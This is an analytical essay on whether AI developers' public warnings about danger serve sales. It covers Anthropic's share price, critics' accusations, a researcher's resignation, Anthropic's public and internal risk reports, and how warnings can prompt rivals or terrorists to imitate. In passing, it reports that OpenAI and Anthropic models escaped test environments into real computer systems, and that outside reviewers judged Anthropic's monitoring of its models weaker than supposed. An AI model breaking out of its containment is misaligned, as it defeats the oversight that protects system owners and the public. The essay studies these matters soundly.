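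Anthropic's shares fell that day from a previous close of $87.64 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*) to as low as $75.61, then closed at $81.91, down 6.5% (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). It was the first time the shares had traded below the $83 offering price.

A proper event study of this fall is impossible because Anthropic's shares had traded for only three days before the report, too few to estimate α or β. The best substitute is to assume that α is zero and β is one, which means subtracting another investment's return from Anthropic's. The table does this for several comparison investments, using prices from Faridi and Moadel.

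| Compared with | Its return | Anthropic's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, full day | −0.65% | −6.5% | −5.9 points |
| Nasdaq 100, full day | −1.57% | −6.5% | −5.0 points |
| SpaceX, early trading | −2% | −9% | −7 points |
| Nvidia, early trading | −7% | −9% | −2 points |
| CoreWeave and Nebius, early trading | −8% | −9% | −1 point |

Anthropic lost about five or six points more than expected relative to the broad market, which would be roughly $80 billion at the lower figure. Relative to other companies that depend on AI, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and the computing-power rental companies CoreWeave and Nebius, it lost only one or two points more than expected.

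Neither set of comparisons is clearly right. Shares in AI companies tend to rise and fall together, so comparing Anthropic with the broad market would attribute the effects of any other bad news for the industry that morning to the Axios report. But if 24/7 Wall St. was right that the whole industry depends on stronger models going on sale, the report could have pushed down Nvidia and CoreWeave as well. Subtracting their losses would then remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, might even have gained from its rivals' trouble, although most of its business is in rockets and satellites.

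### Other explanations for the fall

Investors had many other reasons to sell. Shares in chip makers and data-centre companies were losing some of their gains from the day before, when Jensen Huang had returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Moadel also mentions worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, planned to sell Anthropic's shares because he expected Huang to promote models that anyone can download, which would compete with Claude.

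Other explanations concerned the offering itself. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. The company was valued at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, and one fund manager thought the shares had simply been too expensive. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on their second day of trading in 2012, without any warning about dangerous technology. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported on the afternoon of the fall that the cause was not immediately clear.

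The day before the Axios report is the most useful comparison. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) describes Anthropic's shares falling on November 23 while the Nasdaq 100 was up 5.8% by mid-afternoon. By the rough method in the table, Anthropic trailed the index by more than 5.8 points that day, compared with 5.0 points on the day of the report. Since the larger gap appeared without any alarm, the next day's gap can't confidently be attributed to Axios.

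The wider market had also been falling for weeks. A chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) shows that between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Any fall in AI shares in the month after an autumn warning would therefore mostly reflect this sell-off. A claim that warnings made investors keener would have the same problem, since AI shares had risen for much of the period before October.

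Investors were still eager to buy Anthropic during the sell-off. The $83 offer price was above the range the company had expected (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day 17% higher, although the main American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Banks usually price new shares below what they expect the market to pay, so a first-day rise is normal. By then, more than seven months of public alarms about Anthropic's models had not frightened investors away. They may have bought because of the alarms, in spite of them or without giving them much thought.

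Tracking Anthropic's share price for longer after November 24 would not show how the Axios report affected it. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading on November 30. Funds that copy those indexes must then buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company, and Dina cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. Their purchases would push up the price for reasons unrelated to whether Anthropic's strongest models are safe to release.

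## Whether AI developers warn in order to sell

Critics who accuse AI developers of warning in order to sell are claiming that warnings raise the developers' revenue or hold back their competitors, that the developers know this, and that they would say less if warnings earned them nothing. Anthropic's revenue and share price can show at most that a warning was profitable, not that the company issued it for the money, because a firm may profit from a warning it would have given anyway. Anthropic's sales after the Mythos announcement do little to settle whether warnings raise revenue, and most critics say little about whether developers know of the benefit or would say less without it.

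### The case against the developers

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful version of the argument. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, notes that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the open letter of 2023, and argues that companies this expensive need to sell something of matching power. A technology that could end civilisation would be powerful enough, and should also be able to do routine work such as answering emails. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

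That phrase drops any claim about what developers know or intend. The remaining claim, that warnings have a promotional effect, is easier to defend but is not an accusation against anyone.

Other critics do allege that developers warn in order to sell. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx adds in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of runaway AI agents win press coverage and impress investors.

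In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared the Mythos launch to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling a $100 million shelter to customers you choose. The comparison is unfair about the price, since Anthropic had promised its first partners up to $100 million of free use before they had to pay. Altman granted that some safety concerns are real, but complained that certain people want to keep AI in few hands and that fear is probably the best way to justify it.

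Altman had an interest in saying that fear can sell, because customers impressed by Mythos might leave OpenAI. But his remark is some evidence that developers know this, since he heads one of the two leading companies. It therefore counts against OpenAI as much as against Anthropic. *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, a BBC article (Germain, 2026), lists Altman's own warnings. In 2015 he predicted that AI would most likely end the world but would produce great companies in the meantime, and he later spoke of losing sleep over having launched ChatGPT.

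Germain also recalls that OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked, held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of malicious use and released it months later. Altman has since called those fears misplaced. To a critic, this looks like early practice at using warnings to sell, but it could equally have been a good-faith mistake. The circumstances don't settle the matter, because OpenAI had no product on sale at the time but was looking for investors, and it raised $1 billion from Microsoft that summer.

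### Newport's dilemma

The computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes AI developers' warnings whether or not they increase sales. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report in which it worries that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and regrets that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI equivalent "doom trolling". He argues that developers who believe their warnings are morally obliged to stop building and to spend everything they have on stopping the others, while those who don't are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders.

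Some AI developers believe their own warnings and keep building anyway. Some think a careful company at the front is safer than a careless one, and others find the work interesting and well paid. A company that keeps building may be acting wrongly, but it has not shown that it disbelieves its warnings, just as people who keep smoking often believe the warning on the packet.

Whether a developer should stop depends largely on whether stopping alone would lower the risk. Anthropic says it would not. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does. That position is convenient for a company with shares to sell, but it would also be sensible if rivals would take Anthropic's place within months.

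A reader of Newport's post objected that oil companies knew in the 1970s that their product was dangerous and went to great lengths to hide it. On this view, companies seeking profit normally keep quiet about such dangers. Another reader replied that AI companies also want a higher share price, but get it by publicizing the danger. That reply is plausible because news that a model can break into a bank suggests that it can also write software, whereas news that petrol warms the planet does not suggest to a motorist that the petrol is good.

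### Fear and favourable rules

Some critics think developers issue these warnings more to influence regulation than to attract customers. The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in an article carried by ABC News, that two companies stood to gain when their chief executives told the public that leading models were dangerous, because elections were coming and both firms were preparing to sell shares. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

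Rules can hold back smaller competitors because compliance costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. If every developer had to spend $10 million on outside tests of each model, testing one model would cost Anthropic less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but would use up half the budget of a start-up with $20 million.

Germain reports a nearly opposite suspicion, that fear helps companies avoid regulation by persuading people that only the developers can handle such technology. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, says talk of almost supernatural danger makes people feel powerless and leaves them looking to the companies for help. A developer could want its rivals to be regulated and itself to be trusted, but a theory that fits a demand for regulation and a dislike of it equally well is hard to test.

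Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. As a lobbying campaign, the warnings had achieved little with the federal government by then. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" that helps China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Poor results don't show what the developers' motives were, but the results were sometimes worse for them than silence would have been. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's resignation by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. No developer seeking protection from competitors would choose a law that shut down its own business.

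Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a related charge that talk of extinction distracts from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people. The charge fits warnings about superintelligence better than warnings about hacking, which is a present danger. Events in the summer of 2026 also count against it. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Those announcements drew attention to the kind of existing problem that they are supposed to be hiding, although the companies may have had to disclose the break-ins because the owners of the systems knew about them.

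### Worries that the companies did not invent

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would one day take control, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about advanced AI before DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading laboratories, was founded in 2010. AI companies therefore cannot have invented the fear to sell their products, but they could have adopted it because it was useful, as an insurer may publicise floods it did not cause.

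People who were already worried about AI founded some of these companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. We would expect people like that to issue warnings whether or not doing so helped sales, which weakens the claim that they would say less if it didn't.

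Several large developers rarely issue such warnings. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have mostly sold their models on other grounds, and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed predictions of doom. If warnings reliably won customers, these companies would be giving up sales. A defender of the accusation can answer that warnings win customers only for a firm with a reputation for care, and that a second company calling itself the responsible one gains less because another firm already has that reputation.

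Academics who share the worry have no model to sell. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has spent years on the problem. Academics do gain attention and research money from an alarming subject, so they still have an interest in giving warnings, but a smaller one.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of his posts within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation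 from OpenAI had drawn.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees receive their first shares after six (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned shares in a company about to go public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if warnings about AI raised the price of every AI company. But he accused OpenAI by name, and there were easier ways to raise the value of his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk in 2024, when he left OpenAI and was prepared to lose shares worth millions of dollars rather than promise not to criticise the company.

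A resignation is good evidence of what one person believes but weaker evidence about their employer, because the people who quit are likely to be the most worried. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead, but that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthony Ha, an editor at TechCrunch, objected that nobody can check such a number. That is true, but the reply as a whole makes poor advertising, because admitting that Anthropic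 has no plan exposes a fault in the company and gives buyers no information about what Claude can do.

Amodei then publicly agreed with most of what Coxon had written but, as paddo points out, followed this with a plan to keep building AI. Newport would call this hypocrisy, and it may be, but a chief executive who only wanted to sell would more likely have played down an employee's claim that the company was gambling with lives.

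Anthropic's warnings may also have helped it hire. The State of AI notes that Coxon had joined the company for its reputation for safety. Researchers are scarce, and a developer that openly shares their fears can attract some who would not join a more optimistic rival. The developer benefits commercially from this even if the danger impresses no customers.

### What caution costs

Developers have sometimes put caution ahead of sales. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal safety tests, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Both companies paused some of their testing after the summer's break-ins while they added monitoring.

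An expensive act supports a developer's warning only if the developer could not expect to get the money back. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) reports that Amodei told Fortune a safety-first position reassures corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than others. This is the closest a developer has come on record to admitting that its stance on safety brings in business, so observers should be more cautious about treating safety spending as a sacrifice.

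Amodei, however, describes selling reassurance to customers who buy Claude because it seems safer, not because it seems dangerous. Warnings help make such sales only if they are about AI in general and lead buyers to look for a careful supplier, which is roughly what Altman meant by the bomb and the shelter.

### The August risk report

Newport lost patience over Anthropic's report "When AI builds itself", which described the possibility that AI agents would improve themselves beyond human control. Two months before its prospectus became public, Anthropic published a risk report that covered the same subject. An outside evaluator later compared the published version with the confidential one.

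The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

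The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

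This is odd behaviour for a company that exaggerates to impress. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, with a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, Anthropic had good reason to round 1.97 up. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

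The understatement does not prove that Anthropic is candid, however. A company that admits to crossing its own threshold invites harder questions from regulators and the public, so a company can have a selfish reason to understate a danger as well as to exaggerate one. Few customers read long risk reports, so a developer could also write sober reports for specialists and make dramatic claims when it launches a product.

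### Airlines and the trouble with selling fear

Gioino thinks Anthropic's talk of danger is a commercial mistake of the kind that airlines learned to avoid. The airlines' unwritten rules of the 1930s kept even mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of advertisements, because each might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a period of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to the security expert Glen Winn, whom Gioino cites, the bombing finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

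Anthropic has used fear in an actual advertisement. Its television commercial "There's hope in hard questions" showed a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman mistook it for satire. Most companies advertise AI differently. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, which suggests that marketing departments don't generally expect fear to sell AI to the public.

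Public opinion gives them some reason. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei denies that warnings are to blame and thinks the industry has not yet delivered the benefits it promised. According to Gizmodo, CNBC reported before the prospectus appeared that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI as a key risk to its business. This suggests that the company knows frightening the public could hurt it.

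But the airline comparison fits business customers less well, because they expect most of the harm from a model's hacking skills to fall on other people. Gioino concedes that engineers, business buyers and investors see Anthropic's concern about catastrophe as diligence. A developer that stirs up fear may therefore lose goodwill among the public and gain some among the people who sign large contracts. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so a developer that cared only about sales might accept that trade. Serazio's commercials don't rule this out, because they were aimed at a television audience.

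### Evidence that would separate the motives

A developer's commercial success after a warning, which critics usually cite, barely distinguishes sincere warnings from strategic ones, because both kinds of developer would warn about a powerful model and both would sell it. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be motivated by worry or purely by sales. If 80% of worried developers and 90% of sales-driven ones would warn about a strong new model, a warning raises the observer's estimate that the developer is sales-driven from 50% to only 53%.

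Evidence is more useful when worried developers and sellers would produce it at very different rates. A seller is unlikely to have a private assessment more worrying than its public one, since exaggeration should make the public one more worrying. Suppose this pattern occurs with 40% of worried developers, who may keep some findings confidential, and 10% of sellers. Seeing it would then lower the observer's estimate that the developer is a seller from 53% to about 22%.

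The evidence on Anthropic mostly suggests that it understates risks in public rather than exaggerating them. Its private estimate of the research speed-up was closer to the threshold than the public wording implied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how many alarming things the company had published voluntarily, assuming that it had not left out the worst.

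These comparisons have limits. Anthropic shared the internal report with outsiders, so it is less private than an email between colleagues. The comparisons also cover only research speed and monitoring. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a similar comparison for the hacking claims in the Mythos announcement, although independent tests confirmed many of them.

Internal documents about publicity would be the most direct evidence. A memo in which staff choose a frightening phrase to attract customers would support the accusation, while one in which the sales team urges the safety team to tone down a warning would count against it. No such document appears to be public, but lawsuits and government investigations sometimes reveal internal documents years later, as they did with the tobacco companies.

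A prospectus seems a good test of whether an AI developer means its warnings, because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss extinction at little risk, as part of its brand, until the share sale obliged it to repeat the point under legal liability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its acknowledgement that the concern exists within its own organisation. Anthropic also warns in the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

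But investors mostly sue over risks that a company left out, so cautious lawyers would write a long and frightening list whether or not their client was sincere. The list does show that Anthropic kept making the claim once a false statement could be expensive.

### More than one motive

Kirsten Korosec, another TechCrunch editor, thinks that many researchers and executives really are afraid and that their fear also happens to suit the company. Korosec calls the result a show of strength, possibly an unintended one, because nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. In an ordinary market, a warning that a product might kill everyone would reduce the seller's value, but AI investors may take the danger as a sign that the company is ahead. Korosec's colleague Sean O'Kane doubted that the incidents of 2026 were presented for effect and thought they looked like the work of companies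 that did not fully understand how their models behave.

A company with thousands of employees can have several motives at once because different people shape different parts of a warning. Researchers find the danger and describe it. Managers decide whether to hold the model back, and communications staff choose the headline, the date and the famous partners to feature. A commercial motive is most likely to show in those later choices. In the Mythos case, the OpenBSD flaw would have been just as real if Anthropic had reported it privately to OpenBSD's maintainers and to governments, and published the details without a launch.

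The accusation that developers warn in order to sell is therefore stronger as a claim about how prominently they warn than as a claim about whether they believe the warning. A developer could answer it by doing something a seller would not, such as warning just as prominently about an abandoned model that it will never sell and has no plans to replace.

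## Rivals and governments that copy what they are warned about

If a developer warned prominently about a model it would never sell, few people could accuse it of advertising, but its rivals could still read the warning and build a similar model. This imitation is also a promotional effect, even though the developer earns nothing from it and may lose its lead. Governments and terrorists can also copy what they are warned about.

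### Information hazards and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so an exaggerated warning that leads people to pursue a weapon that doesn't work is not an information hazard, even though it has prompted imitation.

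A warning can prompt imitation by proving that something is possible. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard and gives the atomic bomb as an example. Once one country has set off a bomb, others know that their own research could succeed.

A warning can also lead people to pursue a danger they would have overlooked, even if the facts are already public. This risk is called an attention hazard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hostile group knows of 40 possible methods of attack, only one of which would work, and can try only two. Choosing at random gives it a 5% chance of success. If officials publicly name the four methods that worry them most, and the one that works is among them, choosing two of those four raises the group's chance to 50%, even though nobody has told it how to carry out an attack.

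Fear of being left behind can prompt imitation even without new technical information. American engineers already knew that satellites were possible when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in 1957. Bostrom describes the Apollo programme as a direct response to the embarrassment the launch caused the United States.

Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that each person who helps build something dangerous affects when it arrives, even if, as builders often say, somebody else would have built it anyway. He adds that even a month's delay can matter if the danger lasts until someone develops a defence. The effect of a warning on imitation is therefore how much sooner or later the copy appeared than it would have without the warning.

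### The weapons that al-Qaeda noticed

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. Imitators rarely record where they got an idea, but the Wall Street Journal recovered this letter from an al-Qaeda computer after the fall of the Taliban. The website 911plus reproduces an excerpt from a book by the journalist Peter Bergen.

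This is almost purely an attention hazard. The warnings revealed no secret, because Zawahiri knew that Western countries had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes the stronger claim that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme.

Zawahiri's letter is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it is one man's explanation to a colleague, and he may have stressed the enemy's fear to make the weapons sound worthwhile. Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty, so al-Qaeda's wish to kill on a large scale did not come from Western speeches. News of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway could also have caught al-Qaeda's attention even if no official had commented on it.

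A government can draw the same lesson from a ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan concluded from the ban that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War.

Al-Qaeda gained much less from its interest than Japan did. In the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Bergen (2026) reviews the chemical and biological attacks that terrorists have attempted and finds that almost all were crude. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited trained scientists, yet its subway attack killed 13 people. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions, not the gas, killed the victims. The warnings that caught Zawahiri's attention had wrongly described these weapons as easy to make. They may have attracted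 al-Qaeda to a method that killed fewer people than ordinary bombs.

Bergen fears that AI will give these groups the skill they lacked. He describes no case of terrorists using AI for weapons of mass destruction, but in one study 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. If AI does make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, drawing attention to them will become more dangerous than it was in 1999.

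Lewis and colleagues explain that publishing a fact does little harm if the only people likely to misuse it are a few sophisticated ones, because they probably know it already or will soon find it out. Publishing is riskier when many unskilled people might misuse the fact, since most of them would never have discovered it themselves. An AI company's competitors are sophisticated, and most criminals who might want a hacking model are not, so the same warning can contain nothing new for competitors and still be useful to criminals.

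### Szilard and the American bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later tried to keep the danger quiet by asking colleagues not to publish their research on fission, the splitting of atoms. As Bostrom explains, Szilard had to either give no reason and persuade few of them, or give the reason and spread the dangerous idea further. Some colleagues agreed, but others wanted their work in the journals or thought science should always be open.

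In 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to help him warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The US government eventually responded with the Manhattan Project, which built the weapon it had been warned about as fast as it could. The fear turned out to be unfounded, because Germany never came close to a bomb, but in *Information Hazards* Bostrom still considers it reasonable given what people knew at the time.

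Szilard's letter was only one cause of the American bomb project. Government committees deliberated for a long time, and the British, who were also studying the question, had to press the Americans to go further. The Manhattan Project began only in 1942, three years after the letter and after the United States had entered the war. Fission was already in the scientific journals, so American physicists would have seen that a bomb was possible without Szilard. The letter probably got officials interested sooner, but nobody can say by how many months.

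Szilard wanted the government to take up the research, so his warning did not backfire when it did. But he lost control of what followed. Most of the scientists carried on after Germany surrendered, and Szilard failed to persuade the government to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area instead of dropping it on a city.

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. Its spies had helped, but Bostrom cites a historian's judgement that Soviet scientists would have succeeded without them within another year or two. A warning usually contains far less information than a spy's report, so it should save a capable rival less time, unless the rival would not have started without it.

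### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders reasoned much as Szilard had. Co-founder Elon Musk had been saying since 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that people probably could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several colleagues announced OpenAI that December. The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

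In February 2023 Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, had been critical in the decision to start the company and had helped DeepMind get funding. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants such companies to stop, but he still credited warnings about AI with helping to create a leading AI company.

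Neural networks had also been improving rapidly since 2012, Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and talented researchers could have found investors for another laboratory even if nobody had feared extinction. Fear better explains why the new company took the form it did than why it was founded, since an ordinary start-up would not have begun as a non-profit that promised to share its research. Anthropic's founders later followed a similar path.

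### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

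Outsiders had already copied the full GPT-2 model. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a version of the same size online, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that a copy would help researchers prepare for misuse, and they wanted to show how easily others could make one.

OpenAI's technical paper did the most to make this possible. It described GPT-2's size and design, and the design came from research that Google had published in 2017. People could have learned how to build GPT-2 from the paper even if the announcement had not been alarming. Other groups were also training large models for their own reasons. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had a model of about the same size by May 2019, and the chip maker Nvidia announced one in August that was more than five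 times as large.

Nobody needs to rebuild a model they can download, so withholding GPT-2 gave Gokaslan and Cohen a reason to make an exact substitute and gave the press a reason to write about it. But the warning also made Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, more cautious. He built a copy that June and planned to publish it, then changed his mind after discussing the risks with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Text generators as good as GPT-2 would probably have appeared in 2019 or 2020 whatever OpenAI had said, so the warning seems to have affected who copied GPT-2 and shifted the timing by a few months at most.

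### What rivals did after Mythos

OpenAI responded publicly soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, expanding a programme that gives approved security specialists greater access to its models. Ding notes that the programme had existed since February, and that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to an early version of Mythos Preview on several hacking tests that spring. A company cannot plan, train and test a leading model in a few weeks, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before it heard Anthropic's warning. The warning could still have influenced when OpenAI released the model or how prominently it described the model's hacking skills.

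To show that a warning sped up a rival, a researcher would have to compare what the rival did with what it had already scheduled. Ding adds that researchers should distinguish attempts to build stronger models from giving defenders wider access, which need not make the race more dangerous. OpenAI's expanded programme looks more like the latter.

Better evidence of copying comes from mathematics. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that another group had made a breakthrough. Those rumours included no warning about danger. Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning about Mythos Preview, so OpenAI would have learned much of what it needed to know from an ordinary product launch that included those scores.

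Developers of open-weight models can spread a dangerous skill furthest because anyone can download their models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. That would put them roughly level with the closed models of March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected other groups to release models with similar skills within about 18 months. If Epoch AI's estimate applies to Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could test, some groups did so in about a third of that time.

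A single estimate of the gap can't show why it is so short. If the warning had drawn open-weight developers towards hacking, their models should have caught up faster in hacking than in other skills after April. If they caught up no faster in hacking, ordinary progress would be the better explanation. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer that copied only its coding skills would probably get much of the hacking ability as well.

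### When a rival should speed up

Ding's model of a laboratory that may warn while a competitor watches also covers the competitor's decision. When a warning is verified, the competitor learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier, and that the laboratory is probably advanced, which makes catching up more valuable.

In Ding's worked example, a competitor that speeds up gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. It also loses 3, or 6 if the danger is real. After a warning, the competitor therefore benefits overall from speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced. Of the laboratories with dangerous findings, 70% are advanced, so if all of them published, the competitor would always speed up.

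Advanced laboratories expect that a warning may lead a competitor to speed up, so they often keep quiet, which lowers their share of the warnings. If the competitor sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. If it never did, they would warn as often as other laboratories, and speeding up would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after only some warnings.

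How often it does so depends on what the laboratory gains from warning. Ding assumes that a warning helps defenders repair the weakness, which benefits the laboratory because an accident would hurt it too. The laboratory may also receive an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Customers and investors attracted by a warning would be another such reward. The table gives the results for four sizes of reward, and its last column compares the chance of an accident with what it would be if nobody could issue warnings.

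| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the competitor speeds up after a warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

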